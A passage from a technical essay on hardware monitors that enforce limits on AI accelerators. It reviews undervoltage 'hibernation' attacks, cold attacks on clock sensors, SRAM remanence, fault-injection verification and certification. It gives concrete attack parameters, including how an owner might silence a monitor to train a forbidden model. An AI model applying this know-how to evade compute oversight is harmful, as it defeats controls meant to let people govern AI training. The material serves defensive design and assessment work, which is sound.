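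Clearing the memory in step 4 keeps a half-trained model from remaining there after its log ends. An honest owner loses only the work done since the last saved copy.

If the monitor fails at any step, the accelerator stays blocked until someone repairs it. Repairs are awkward when nobody is supposed to open the enclosure. Petrie and Aarne therefore suggest that an enclosure holding many accelerators include spares, so it can keep working after a few fail.

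## Keeping the response working when the supply collapses

Resetting a chip or erasing a key takes power, so an attacker may try to cut the supply before the response finishes. If the voltage falls to zero, the keys in the monitor's registers disappear, which at least prevents their theft. A partial drop is worse if it leaves the voltage too low for the logic to work but high enough for the registers to keep their data.

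### The gap between the two voltages

*Chypnosis*, accepted at the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, measured this gap on FPGAs from AMD and Microchip. The AMD chip normally runs at 1 V. The researchers loaded it with a circuit that counted clock cycles and tried to write a known value to a register. They lowered the voltage, restored it and checked the results. Above 0.85 V, the circuit worked at every clock speed they tried, up to 150 MHz. As the voltage fell further, the counter failed first at the highest speeds. Below 0.7 V, more and more writes left the old value in place, and at about 0.63 V the chip lost its contents.

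The gap was much wider on the Microchip FPGA, which stopped computing at about 0.9 V but kept its data down to 0.2 V. In this state, which the researchers call hibernation, a counter stopped, then continued from the same number when the voltage returned, however long the pause had lasted. On an AMD chip, they photographed the faint light that switching transistors give off. A ring oscillator was visible in the images at normal voltage but not during hibernation, which showed that its logic had stopped.

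Hibernation helps an attacker who wants to read a key directly from a chip's registers. One method images the registers with a laser and takes several milliseconds per pixel, but a register on a 100 MHz clock can change every 10 nanoseconds, so the attacker has to stop the clock. Many secure chips generate their clock internally, where the attacker can't reach it, but a low enough voltage still stops it.

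### Drops that outran the voltage sensors

A chip with a voltage sensor should erase its keys before it reaches hibernation. *Chypnosis* tested the sensors built into both companies' FPGAs with a slow drop and a fast one:

| Built-in sensor | Slow drop | Fast drop |
|---|---|---|
| AMD's voltage sensor | About 400 milliseconds: alarm | About 80 µs: no alarm |
| Microchip's anti-tamper module | About 62 milliseconds: alarm | About 430 ns: no alarm and no erasure |

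An attacker could produce the fast drops only with access to the circuit board and a core supply that had very little capacitance to slow the fall. An intact enclosure would prevent both.

Microchip's module missed the fast drop more often when its clock ran slowly, as expected if the drop fell between two readings. AMD's result is harder to explain because its sensor takes a million readings a second and should have taken dozens during an 80-microsecond drop. The researchers suspect that each reading takes longer to become available than the documentation implies. They also note that the sensor has its own supply, but the registers that control it probably stop working when the rest of the chip does.

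They then ran a version of OpenTitan's Earl Grey on an AMD FPGA, with AMD's sensor in place of the chip's own. They used the alert handler's fastest setting, which needs as few as four clock cycles, or 167 nanoseconds at 24 MHz. The 80-microsecond drop lasted nearly 500 times longer, yet the chip did not overwrite its key. The delay must have been in the sensor or its connection, so this experiment is weak evidence against the alert handler. The researchers argue that a drop faster than 167 nanoseconds would defeat the handler even with a perfect sensor. They say their equipment could produce one, but the fastest drop they report took 430 nanoseconds.

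The sensors were not tested in production Earl Grey chips. Those chips also have asynchronous power-okay resets, which may protect them better than the FPGA version.

### An alarm without an erasure

A sensor that monitors the clock gives a second chance to detect hibernation. *On Borrowed Time* (Dumitru, Moos and colleagues, 2025) describes two such sensors, designed to erase a chip's secrets whenever its clock stops. The first uses a phase-locked loop, whose lock signal drops within about one missed clock cycle. It suits a chip whose clock runs continuously, but the loop uses a lot of power and starts too slowly for a circuit whose clock often pauses.

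The second sensor sends the clock down a chain of delay elements and compares the signal at several points. While the clock runs, some points are high and others low. If the clock stops, all the points soon have the same value, which triggers the alarm. The chain's total delay must exceed half a clock period, or the points would also briefly have the same value during every normal cycle.

For a circuit running at 8 MHz, half a clock period is 62.5 nanoseconds, but Dumitru and colleagues chose a delay of about 360 nanoseconds to allow for clocks between 2.5 and 40 MHz. At 8 MHz, the alarm therefore comes almost three cycles after the clock stops. A monitor with a fixed clock could use a shorter delay chain and react sooner.

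To test the sensors, the team tried to steal encryption keys by measuring how much power a stopped chip draws, which depends slightly on the data it holds. About 1,500 measurements revealed the key of an ordinary encryption circuit without a sensor, but a million were not enough when either sensor was present. The attack also failed if the measurement began within 200 microseconds of the last clock edge, because the effects of earlier switching hid the signal. An erasure that takes less than a microsecond is therefore fast enough against this attack. The team expected the sensors to stop laser imaging as well but did not test this.

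The simplest way to erase a register is to reset it to zero, but only the bits that were 1 change, so the power drawn during the erasure reveals how many there were. Dumitru and colleagues instead overwrote the secrets with random numbers. Overwriting needs a clock edge, so the second sensor generates one after the alarm.

These tests all used the normal supply voltage. *Chypnosis* repeated them during a fast voltage drop, adding one circuit to record whether the alarm triggered and another to show whether the overwriting worked. When the voltage returned, the first circuit had recorded an alarm, but the second still held its old value. Both sensors had detected the stopped clock, but the falling voltage stopped the logic before it could erase anything.

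### Resets that work without a clock

Most registers also come in a version with an asynchronous input that forces them to 0 or 1 immediately, without a clock edge. The researchers found that these inputs still worked during hibernation. Connecting the alarm to them therefore completes the erasure, but brings back the leak from a plain reset.

The repaired design avoids the leak by storing each secret bit in two cells. An alarm forces the first cell to 0 and the second to 1. One cell holds the bit and the other its opposite, and a random selector decides which is which:

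| Secret bit | Selector | First cell (forced to 0) | Second cell (forced to 1) | Cells that change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Neither |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Both |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Both |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Neither |

Whether the bit is 0 or 1, both cells change half the time and neither changes the other half, so an observer cannot infer the bit from the number of changes. Afterwards, every pair holds 0 and 1 regardless of the original data. The chip chooses the selectors in advance, during normal operation, so the erasure does not depend on a random number generator that may have lost power.

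This design stopped the attack on both companies' FPGAs. *Chypnosis* gives its cost on an AMD chip, relative to a small encryption circuit:

| | No clock sensor | Original delay sensor | Repaired version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 116 mW | 138 mW | 143 mW |
| Slowest path | 5.08 ns | 6.01 ns | 6.63 ns |
| Highest clock speed | 196.9 MHz | 166.4 MHz | 150.9 MHz |
| Logic blocks | 1,387 | 4,079 | 4,075 |
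| Registers | 535 | 1,163 | 1,294 |

The repaired version uses 23 per cent more power than the unprotected circuit, and its top speed is 23 per cent lower. It also needs nearly three times as many logic blocks, largely because the designers had to build the delay chain from an FPGA's general-purpose blocks. A custom chip could use much smaller delay elements. The chain doesn't grow with the circuit, so it would take up a smaller share of a larger one. Only the registers that hold secrets need two cells per bit.

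### The repaired sensor in the cold

In *Chypothermia*, Dana, Butler and colleagues (2026) attacked the repaired sensor on a small version of OpenTitan, again running on an AMD FPGA. At room temperature, the sensor detected a fast voltage drop and the chip erased its encryption key. With the test chamber at −36 °C, the sensor did not detect the same drop and the key survived.

Cold slows the transistors in many recent chips, although it speeds them up in older ones. The slower delay chain took longer to detect that the clock had stopped, so the alarm came too late. An attacker might have to heat other chips to get the same effect. The logic in a Microchip FPGA, for example, at first ran faster when the team cooled it.

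The team had set a temperature alarm at −40 °C because some equipment has to work in the Arctic, and the attack stayed just above that limit. A monitor in a data centre does not need such a wide range. For example, it could treat anything below 5 °C as an attack, and a machine delivered in winter could warm up before its first start. The designer would still have to test the erasure over the whole permitted range, including the highest temperatures.

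Dana and colleagues also found a way to keep the sensor working in the cold. They surrounded it with 1,500 small ring oscillators that switch on at low temperatures and act as heaters. These raised the chip's temperature from −29 °C to −22.5 °C, which was enough for the sensor to work again. The heaters increased the power draw of the chip's core from about 30 to 323 milliwatts while they were on.

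In separate experiments, the team cooled three FPGAs with liquid nitrogen, without touching their electrical connections. The clocks failed at about −100, −150 and −176 °C and the built-in sensors became unreliable, but the logic kept its data. A monitor would need to erase its keys as the temperature fell, well before its sensors failed.

### What AMD and Microchip advise

AMD's *Undervoltage-based Static Side-channel Attacks (“Chypnosis”) on FPGAs*, first published in September 2025, lists two product families that AMD believes are affected and 12 products or families still under investigation. AMD advises concerned customers to add a clock monitor and an asynchronous reset to their designs. AMD thinks this can work but has not confirmed that it does.

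Microchip's *PSIRT-118* (2025) gives the same advice for its PolarFire SoC chips. Microchip considers it extremely unlikely that an attacker will steal the keys that protect the FPGA's configuration, because the chip uses them only during programming, which is rare and usually done somewhere trusted. That reasoning would not apply to a monitor whose owner can start a firmware update at any time.

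Both notices predate *Chypothermia*, so a designer who follows them should add temperature limits as well.

It is unclear how well these attacks would work on a custom chip. The voltage sensors that failed were permanent circuits rather than built from configurable logic, so custom hardware can have this weakness. However, *Chypnosis* acknowledges that FPGAs have more internal capacitance than custom chips, which may make them more vulnerable. An earlier version of the paper also describes an attempt to read a chip's memory with a laser at low voltage. The detectors worked and cleared the registers but left the contents of the main memory intact.

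AMD thinks the attack could work on any chip that lacks an effective way to clear sensitive data when the voltage falls. A monitor's designer is better off assuming this is true than waiting for someone to demonstrate the attack on a similar chip.

### Memory that survives a power cycle

Cutting the power completely and restarting may not clear the memory either. In *SRAM Has No Chill*, Mahmod and Hicks (2022) exploited a chip's separate supply pins to keep one power domain running from an external source while they switched the rest of the machine off and on. The machine restarted normally, but the memory in that domain kept its old contents.

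The attack worked on all three Arm chips tested. On two Raspberry Pi boards, it recovered all the data in the processor's first-level caches and in some of its registers. On the third chip, 2.7 per cent of the recovered data was wrong because the start-up code had reused part of the memory. Cooling a chip before briefly cutting its power, an older way to preserve data, recovered nothing usable from this type of memory.

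Software that erases the memory during shutdown does not help, because the attacker cuts the power before it runs. Mahmod and Hicks suggest that hardware clear the memory at the next start, before any program or debugging tool can read it. They found that few chips do this, partly because clearing a large memory delays start-up. The delay would be acceptable for a monitor, since clearing 1 megabyte at 4 bytes per cycle takes 2.6 milliseconds at 100 MHz.

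A partial power cycle can also happen by accident. *Comparative Analysis of SRAM PUF Temperature Susceptibility on Embedded Systems* (2026) warns that a voltage dip can make a microcontroller restart while its memory keeps its old values. Suppose a monitor derives a key from the pattern its memory cells take when they first receive power. After such a restart, it would read the old data instead, derive the wrong key and fail to authenticate itself, so the accelerator would remain blocked.

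Separate power domains also put the training log at risk, because it restarts at zero after a power cycle. An owner who kept the accelerator's memory powered could start a new log with a half-trained model already in place. Mahmod and Hicks did not test this. An accelerator's main memory needs regular refreshing as well as power, but many memory chips have a mode in which they refresh themselves. The monitor should therefore overwrite that memory at start-up rather than rely on the power cycle to clear it.

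### How much time the monitor has

When the supply falls, the monitor must act after the voltage crosses the alarm threshold and before the monitor's logic stops. Suppose the voltage falls steadily from 1 V to 0.6 V in 430 nanoseconds, the alarm triggers at 0.9 V and the logic stops at 0.7 V. The monitor then has 215 nanoseconds to respond, half the time the full drop takes.

Four cycles at 24 MHz take 167 nanoseconds, which leaves 48 nanoseconds for the sensor. On a 200 kHz always-on clock, the same four cycles take 20 microseconds, about 93 times the 215 nanoseconds available. Even one cycle of that clock, at 5 microseconds, is too long. A slow clock lets the logic work at a lower voltage, but that can't make up for the delay.

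A capacitor can buy more time by supplying current after the external supply has gone. The capacitance it needs is

C = I × t / ΔV,

where I is the current the response draws, t is how long the response takes, and ΔV is how far the voltage can fall before the response stops working. For a small circuit that draws 10 milliamperes (mA) and tolerates a fall of 0.1 V:

| Response | Time | Capacitance |
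|---|---|---|
| Asynchronous reset (assumed to take 5 ns) | 5 ns | 0.5 nF |
| Four cycles at 100 MHz | 40 ns | 4 nF |
| Four cycles at 24 MHz | 167 ns | 17 nF |
| Four cycles at 200 kHz | 20 µs | 2 µF |
| Overwriting 4 kilobytes of memory at 24 MHz, 4 bytes per cycle | 43 µs | 4.3 µF |
| Writing a record to permanent memory (assumed to take 1 ms) | 1 ms | 100 µF |

(A nanofarad, nF, is a thousandth of a microfarad, µF.)

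The capacitance needed depends on the current as well as the time. A monitor large enough to recompute some of an accelerator's results might draw 6 watts, or 7.5 amperes at 0.8 V. Keeping all of it running would take 12.5 µF for 167 nanoseconds, or 1,500 µF for 20 microseconds. The designer should therefore put the erasing circuit on a small, separate supply branch and let the rest of the monitor stop.

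That branch needs a one-way connection, such as a diode or an automatic switch, so current can flow into the capacitor but not back to the main supply. Without it, an attacker who pulled the main supply down would drain the capacitor too.

The designer can also store the charge at a higher voltage. If the capacitor sits on a 3.3 V supply ahead of a simple regulator that still works with a 2.3 V input, ΔV is 1 V and the required capacitance falls by a factor of ten.

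Writing to permanent memory needs by far the most stored energy, but the monitor can record a collapse without writing anything during it. The monitor writes a "running" mark to permanent memory each time it starts and removes it only during an orderly shutdown. If the mark is still there at the next start, the previous session ended abruptly. The monitor should also save its log at regular intervals, so that a collapse destroys only the entries made since the last save.

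Clearing the registers on every collapse does an honest owner little harm, because a genuine power cut would have emptied them anyway. However, a brief dip that the monitor could have survived now forces a restart. The monitor should not destroy its permanent keys in response to a collapse alone, since every power cut would then put the building's machines out of use.

### Where the energy comes from

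An attacker can remove or drain a capacitor or battery on an exposed circuit board, or cut its connection to the chip. The energy store therefore has to sit inside the protected boundary, along with the one-way connection and the wires that lead to the erasing circuit.

The smallest capacitors fit on the chip itself. If 1 square millimetre of chip provides about 10 nF, a plausible figure for ordinary on-chip capacitors, 17 nF takes 1.7 square millimetres and 2 µF takes 200, which is 20 times the area of the earlier 10-square-millimetre example monitor. A monitor that responds on a 24 MHz clock can therefore keep its energy reserve on the chip, but one that responds on a 200 kHz clock needs a separate capacitor, which an attacker can disconnect after opening the enclosure.

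| Source of protection | How long it can power a response | Best use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-chip capacitor | Up to about a microsecond | Clearing registers | Takes up chip area |
| Capacitor elsewhere in the enclosure | Microseconds to milliseconds | Clearing memory, finishing a write | Exposed once the enclosure is open |
| Battery in the enclosure | Months or years for a very small circuit | Detecting tampering while the machine is unplugged | Runs down, and is hard to replace |
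| Keys that exist only while the chip has power | Provides no power | Protecting keys after a complete loss of supply | The keys survive hibernation |

Dana and colleagues cite measurements in which some common types of capacitor lost 90 per cent of their capacitance at very low temperatures. A 17 nF capacitor with that loss would hold the voltage up for only 17 nanoseconds, less than half a cycle at 24 MHz. Some ceramic, plastic-film and tantalum types lose less, but the monitor should erase its keys long before the temperature falls that far.

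The 20-microsecond erasure response uses about 0.16 microjoules, and the 0.7 watt-hour coin cell mentioned earlier stores roughly 16 billion times as much. A battery is useful because it can keep a tamper sensor and a real-time clock running while the machine is unplugged. But an owner can leave the machine in storage until the battery is flat and then open the enclosure. The monitor should therefore erase any key that depends on the battery while the battery still has enough charge. An honest owner who stored a machine for too long would then need someone to install new keys.

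Keys that exist only while the chip has power, such as session keys in ordinary registers and the PUF keys described earlier, need asynchronous erasure like any other secret. An unplugged machine no longer holds these keys, but a hibernating chip still has enough power to preserve them.

The monitor can reduce the risk by keeping each key in its registers only while the key is in use, so that a collapse between operations would expose no keys. Dumitru and colleagues recommend clearing sensitive registers after every encryption, whether or not the chip has a clock sensor.

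A key that stays in the same memory cells for years can also leave a readable imprint. *UnTrustZone* shows that stored data slowly changes the electrical properties of a chip's memory cells, and that an attacker can speed this up. The values the cells take when the chip next powers on then reveal what they used to hold. Resetting the cells does not remove the imprint. To limit it, a monitor with a battery-backed key could regularly flip every bit of the stored key, so that each cell holds 0 and 1 for about the same time.

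### Stealing a key and silencing the monitor

The experiments in *Chypnosis* and *Chypothermia* all aimed to steal secrets from a stopped chip. In *Chypnosis*, the researchers used a laser to tell whether a hibernating register held a 0 or a 1. After practising on a chip whose data they knew, they also recovered one byte of an encryption key by measuring how the target chip reflected radio-frequency signals, even though that chip had split the key into three random-looking parts. They did not extract a whole key, but they argue that an attacker could repeat the procedure for each byte, since hibernation lasts as long as the attacker likes.

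Laboratories rent out suitable laser equipment for a few hundred dollars an hour. With one stolen signing key, an attacker could forge reports for many machines until someone noticed the theft and revoked the key.

An owner who only wants to train a forbidden model only has to halt the monitor while the accelerator keeps running, and does not need the key. There seems to be no published test of this attack, and none of the chips in these studies was guarding an accelerator, so what follows is an inference from how the FPGAs behaved.

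The counter on the Microchip FPGA continued after hibernation as if it had never stopped. A monitor without an asynchronous reset might do the same. The owner could lower the monitor's supply voltage, run the forbidden work and restore the voltage. The monitor would continue with its next instruction, and its log would show neither a restart nor a gap. If its real-time clock had also stopped, the monitor would have no internal evidence of the missing hours.

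Because the monitor has its own regulator, an attacker can collapse its supply while the accelerator keeps running. On a shared supply, a collapse would stop both chips. The designer can get the same effect with separate regulators by wiring the monitor's power-okay signal to the accelerator's regulator, so that the accelerator loses power whenever the monitor does. The gate described earlier provides a second safeguard.

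Even if the monitor can only report, the asynchronous reset helps by turning a hidden pause into a restart that the monitor can record. An inspector can also compare the monitor's clock with an outside one. If the monitor counted only 20 hours over a 24-hour period, it was not running for four hours.

The owner would have to repeat this attack on every accelerator in the forbidden job, unlike someone who steals a key. With the regulators inside the enclosures, the owner of a job on 10,000 accelerators would have to open 10,000 enclosures without leaving marks that an inspector could find.

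## Testing the design and judging the result

Few designers would have predicted from the circuit diagram that cold would defeat the repaired clock sensor in *Chypothermia*. Mistakes in the logic are cheapest to fix before manufacture, but only real silicon shows how sensors and regulators behave, so a monitor needs both kinds of testing. A sensible order of work is:

1. While writing the design, inject simulated faults during routine tests.
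2. After synthesis, check the most important circuits with formal tools, which search all possible inputs instead of trying examples.
3. Analyse the processor together with its start-up code.
4. After layout, repeat the formal checks and simulate short clock cycles and low voltages with realistic wire delays.
5. On the first chips, measure when each sensor trips.
6. Attack those chips, first ignoring the sensors' alarms and then with the alarms active.
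7. Give an outside laboratory finished monitors connected to working accelerators.

lowRISC does much of this for OpenTitan. Its engineers run a commercial fault simulator alongside their daily tests, and they have modified another simulator so that it can repeat the experiments they carry out on finished chips. When a laser pulse makes a chip misbehave, they can then look for the cause in a simulation where every signal is visible.

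### Checking the gates after synthesis

Synthesis produces a netlist, which lists every gate and its connections. The tool described in *SYNFI* copies part of this netlist and changes one or more gates in the copy, for example by making one always output 0. It then searches for inputs that make the copy's output differ from the original's without raising an alarm. If no such inputs exist, the circuit withstands that fault.

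The tool found serious weaknesses in OpenTitan's encryption block, which had no protection against faults at the time. A single fault could change the number of encryption rounds or release unfinished results to software. The engineers responded by running three copies of the controlling state machine. After that change, one or two faults could no longer force the release of unfinished results. Three simultaneous faults could, but only in 0.02 per cent of the 35 million combinations checked. The check took 38 hours on a 72-core computer.

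OpenTitan's life cycle controller uses a four-bit escalation signal, 1001 for "on" and 0110 for "off", so suppressing it should take four bit flips. But the outer two bits always match, and so do the inner two. The synthesis software merged each matching pair into one register, so two flips were enough. The same thing happened to the command that erases flash memory before the chip enters its repair state. The engineers configured the software not to merge those registers, and a new check confirmed that an attacker would again need four flips. A monitor's "permit" signal could lose half its protection in the same way without any change to the source code.

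*SYNFI* treats a fault as a wrong logical value at a chosen gate. It doesn't model signal delays or where gates sit on the chip. A voltage dip slows every gate on a rail, so it can corrupt many values in the same cycle. A circuit proven to withstand two faults may therefore still fail under a single glitch.

### Checking a processor with its start-up code

A processor is harder to check because a wrong value can sit in a register for thousands of cycles before anything uses it. A tool that follows the circuit for a fixed number of cycles may stop before then. *Fault-Resistant Partitioning of Secure CPUs for System Co-Verification against Faults* (Tollec, Hadžić and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by dividing the processor's registers into groups. It proves that one fault can corrupt at most one group without raising an alarm, and that this remains true from each cycle to the next. The result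 therefore holds for any program, however long it runs.

The team, from the French research institute CEA-List, Graz University of Technology and several partners, applied the method to a development version of Ibex, OpenTitan's lockstep processor. They proved that the lockstep detects any single bit flip in either core or in the circuit that compares them. But they also found two weaknesses:

- **The shared register file.** Both cores use one set of working registers, and only the main core reads it. A fault at any of 172 places in the selection circuit could fetch the wrong register, and both cores would then receive the same wrong value. The cores agree, so the comparator stays silent.
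- **The comparison switch.** A one-bit register turns the comparison off for a few cycles after a reset, while the second core catches up. An attacker who cleared that bit later would disable the whole lockstep.

OpenTitan strengthened the switch and adopted a fix for the register file, which the team proved secure against any single bit flip. Reviewers reproduced the results of Tollec and colleagues.

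The team then simulated the register-file faults in complete programs on the unfixed processor, to see which of them an attacker could use:

| Program | Attacker's goal | Faults tried | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTitan's start-up signature check | Run unsigned code | 122,048 | 0 |
| Encryption in software, key preparation | Corrupt one byte in a way that helps reveal the key | 5,760 | 532 |
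| Encryption in software, main rounds | Same | 38,912 | 4,084 |
| PIN check with the most countermeasures | Get in with a wrong PIN | 7,424 | 1 |
| Same | Keep the number of remaining tries from falling | 7,424 | 61 |

The start-up code survived because its own countermeasures caught the faults that the hardware missed. However, 26,810 of those simulations, or 22 per cent, ended at a time limit. When that happens, the fault has usually disrupted the program without achieving the attacker's goal, but the attack might still have succeeded if the simulation had run longer.

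CEA-List's *Analyzing robustness of secure systems against fault injection attacks* calls this the first demonstration that a processor and its boot code are robust against fault injection, but the result holds only for one flipped bit at a time. CEA-List plans to compare such results with laboratory measurements and to model several faults at once. The French cybersecurity agency ANSSI is evaluating formal methods for its own analysis of OpenTitan.

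The proof also doesn't cover sleep mode. Its model assumes that every register receives the same running clock, so the team disabled the unit that stops the clock. A monitor's designer would have to analyse the sleep controller separately, because it is one of the most likely targets and the proof excludes it.

### Simulating a shortened clock cycle

In *CRAFT*, Malik, Mihir and Aysu (2025) modelled clock glitches by shortening chosen clock cycles in a netlist with estimated gate delays, then checked which registers captured a wrong value. The target was an open-source processor running a program that recognises handwritten digits.

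One simulation study tested 9,248 combinations of instruction, processing stage and glitch shape. Of these, 248 caused a fault that the study classed as critical, such as a skipped instruction or a jump to the wrong address. Jumps and loads from memory were the most vulnerable instructions. The study traced many of the faults to one long path between fetching an instruction and decoding it, which a designer could shorten or give more time.

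Some glitches turned a valid instruction into an invalid one, which the processor detected. Others made it load zeros or a partly wrong number from memory without raising an error. On a monitor, such a silent fault could replace a workload measurement with zero.

The team then tried four types of fault on an FPGA running the same processor. Three matched the simulation. In the fourth, a register received a different wrong value instead of the zeros the simulation predicted, and the program jumped to a different address than expected. Malik and colleagues suspect that the final wiring changed some of the delays. The simulation predicted well where the processor would fail, but was less accurate about the exact wrong value.

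They set aside glitches that only froze the processor, because these have limited use in an ordinary attack. An attacker targeting a monitor may only want to freeze it, so an assessor should count a freeze as a successful attack unless the accelerator stops too.

| Method | Fault it models | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| SYNFI | A few wrong gates in a chosen part of the circuit | Signal delays, layout, faults shorter than a cycle, circuit states that the user does not specify |
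| Fault-resistant partitioning | One flipped bit anywhere in the processor | Sleep, and glitches that flip many bits |
| Start-up code simulation | Register-file faults that the hardware misses | Other inputs, longer runs, several faults |
| CRAFT | One badly timed clock cycle | Final wire delays, low voltage, programs and instructions not simulated |

None of these methods includes the glitch detectors, the regulators or the gate that stops the accelerator, so a clean result at this stage justifies making the chip but does not show that it will resist these attacks.

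### Measuring the sensors on real chips

An FPGA is a poor substitute for the finished chip in these tests. lowRISC does not inject faults into its FPGA prototypes, because the results often do not carry over to manufactured silicon. (Its engineers do use FPGAs to look for information leaks through power consumption.)

The first measurements on silicon should establish when each sensor trips. For every supply, the assessor varies the depth and length of a voltage dip and records where the sensor raises an alarm and where the logic starts to produce errors. An attacker could exploit any dip that makes the logic fail before the sensor raises an alarm. The assessor then repeats the measurement with shortened clock cycles, both alone and combined with low voltage.

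The attacks come next, and the assessor should begin with the alarms recorded but ignored. If the chip resets at every alarm, nobody learns whether the logic behind the sensors is weak. The two results then combine:

chance of undetected success = chance of a useful fault × chance that the sensors miss it.

Suppose a test program that repeats a vulnerable instruction has a fault useful to an attacker in one attempt out of ten. After 30,000 attempts, there will be about 3,000 such faults. If the sensors catch all of them, their miss rate is probably below one in 1,000. If the monitor's real signature check has a useful fault only once in 1,000 attempts, the chance that an attempt causes a useful fault the sensors miss is below about one in a million. Testing that directly would take 3 million attempts. This estimate holds only if the sensors miss faults in the test program and the real check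 equally often, so the final campaign should still attack the real program with the alarms active.

That campaign has to cover every supply in every operating state. A monitor with six supplies might need tests at three temperatures, in three states (running, light sleep and deep sleep) and during four transitions (starting up, entering sleep, waking and losing power). That makes 6 × 3 × 7 = 126 combinations. At one attempt a second, a single test bench would need 146 days to make 100,000 attempts on each. Tests that restart the chip each time would take longer.

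While the chip is asleep, there is no running program to divert, so the assessor should count an attack as successful if it changes the time, the log or the list of events that may wake the chip. The assessor should test both slow and fast supply drops, because the built-in sensors in *Chypnosis* detected only the slow ones. The accelerator should also run its noisiest workload during part of the testing, in case that noise hides a glitch or sets off the alarms.

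### OpenTitan's open test framework

lowRISC and its partners have published a test software framework that designers can build on. One part runs on a laboratory computer and controls the equipment, including a voltage glitcher and a station that moves an electromagnetic pulse coil over the chip. The other part is firmware that runs on the OpenTitan chip.

For each attempt, the computer sends the settings. The firmware puts the registers into a known state, clears old alerts, and then switches a pin to signal the equipment that the critical operation is starting. After the operation, the firmware checks for corrupted registers and reports any alerts, so an assessor can separate faults the chip detected from faults it missed.

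The collection has more than 230 tests, some of which cover how the chip resists passive measurement. Characterisation tests target a single part, such as one branch instruction, while production tests target the cryptographic software that customers will use. Certification laboratories use the same framework, so they can repeat the developers' experiments.

The signal on the pin gives the tester an advantage that an attacker would not have on a finished product, so the results err toward overstating how vulnerable the chip is. Relying on the chip to report its own condition is riskier, because the glitch may have corrupted the report. For a monitor, separate equipment should also measure whether the accelerator stopped.

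### Fraunhofer AISEC's evaluation

In 2026 the German research institute Fraunhofer AISEC published *OpenTitan Silicon Evaluation*, a summary of its tests on engineering samples and production versions of the OpenTitan chip Earl Grey. Chromebooks already contain Earl Grey, and Google will soon use it in its data centres. The team assumed a very strong attacker with physical access to the chip. It exposed the silicon by etching and milling, located critical circuits from the faint light they emit, and attacked the processor, memory and cryptographic units using methods that included precise laser pulses and measurements of information leaks. The laboratory also has equipment for electromagnetic pulses.

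The summary contains almost no results. It describes the project as identifying "key security vulnerabilities" but does not list them, and it gives no number of attempts or success rate. It does not mention voltage or clock glitching. Fraunhofer AISEC concludes that the chip "has been scrutinized", which is weaker than saying that it withstood the attacks. The laboratory's certificate, at the highest Common Criteria assurance level, covers its site and procedures, not the chips it tests.

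The evaluation still has some value because capable outsiders examined finished silicon and the test tools are public. But someone assessing a monitor could not use it to estimate how long an attack would take. A treaty partner should insist on seeing the full report, including failed attempts.

### How much a clean test proves

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of seeing no success in n independent attempts is

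(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−pn).

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of seeing no successes in n attempts falls to 5 per cent when pn is about 3. This is the source of the 3/n limit used earlier for missed glitches. If 100,000 attempts all fail, the upper limit on the success rate is 3 in 100,000 at 95 per cent confidence. An attacker who succeeded at that rate and made one attempt a second would need about nine hours on average.

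| Attempts without a success | Upper limit on the success rate | Length of the test | Attacker's average wait at that limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 17 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 28 hours | 9 hours |
| 10 million | 3 in 10 million | 116 days | 39 days |
| 1 billion | 3 in 1 billion | 32 years | 11 years |

The wait in the last column is always a third of the testing time, which is the longest average wait a clean test can guarantee if the attacker works as fast as the tester. Ten benches running for three months provide thirty months of testing, which would guarantee an average wait of ten months. The actual average wait may be much longer than the test can guarantee.

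Even this limit applies only to the settings that the assessor tried. Suppose the 100,000 attempts were spread evenly over 1,000 combinations of depth, length and timing, 100 for each. A combination that works 3 per cent of the time would still have a 5 per cent chance of never succeeding in the test. An attacker who found it would need about half a minute to succeed. The assessor should therefore search widely first, then concentrate on the most promising settings.

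Chips also differ from one another. If all ten chips tested survive, up to 26 per cent of the production run could still be vulnerable, at the same level of confidence. About 300 chips would all have to survive to bring that figure below 1 per cent.

### Why lockout matters as much as the success rate

Making each glitch ten times less likely to succeed would raise the average wait from nine hours to four days, which is little trouble for an owner with years to spare. Limiting the number of attempts does much more. Suppose the monitor locks after ten alarms and stays locked until an inspector has examined it. The chance of breaking it first depends on how often a failed attempt raises an alarm. At a success rate of 3 in 100,000:

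| Failed attempts that raise an alarm | Attempts before lockout | Chance of breaking one monitor | Monitors locked for each one broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10 | 0.03% | 3,300 |
| 1 in 10 | 100 | 0.3% | 330 |
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 3% | 33 |
| Any, but with no lockout | Unlimited | Nearly certain in time | 0 |

At $30,000 per accelerator, the owner would idle about $100 million of hardware for each success in the first row and $1 million in the third. An assessor should report how many failed attempts went unnoticed, as well as how many succeeded, because attempts that have no effect and raise no alarm don't idle any of the attacker's hardware.

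The counter that triggers the lockout needs its own attack tests. *SYNFI* showed that a single fault could stop OpenTitan's counter of state changes from advancing from 23 to its limit of 24. The two values differ in three bits, but one gate controlled all three. The attacker gained only one extra attempt, so the researchers considered the attack impractical. On a monitor, however, an attacker might combine such a fault with every glitch.

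### What FIPS 140-3 establishes

A buyer who cannot run these tests may look for a certificate. NIST's *FIPS PUB 140-3* is the United States government's standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware and software that hold keys and perform encryption. It has four levels and takes its requirements from the international standard ISO/IEC 19790.

The requirements most relevant to glitching begin at Level 3. According to a comparison by the testing laboratory atsec (2024), a Level 3 module must either have environmental failure protection or undergo environmental failure testing. A Level 4 module must have the protection, along with defences against deliberately induced faults.

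ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2025) defines environmental failure protection as features that guard a module against compromise when conditions leave its normal range. In practice, these are sensors that shut the module down or erase its secrets. Environmental failure testing instead checks whether the module stays secure without them. According to AMD's *Physical Security*, both aim to keep a module secure when someone forces it outside its normal range.

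Level 3 testing has traditionally changed the temperature and voltage gradually until the module shuts down or erases its secrets. A module could pass and still fail to detect a voltage drop that lasts less than a microsecond, so a Level 3 certificate is weak evidence that it resists glitching. A Level 4 certificate is stronger evidence because that level addresses induced faults directly, but a buyer can't tell from the level alone how many attempts the module withstood. ISO/IEC warns that conformity "is not sufficient to ensure that a module is secure".

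### What Common Criteria establishes

Common Criteria is an international certification scheme in which a licensed laboratory looks for ways to attack a product and rates the effort each attack would take. That rating, the attack potential, combines five factors:

| Factor | What the laboratory considers | Position of a monitor's owner |
|---|---|---|
| Time | How long the attack takes | Has years |
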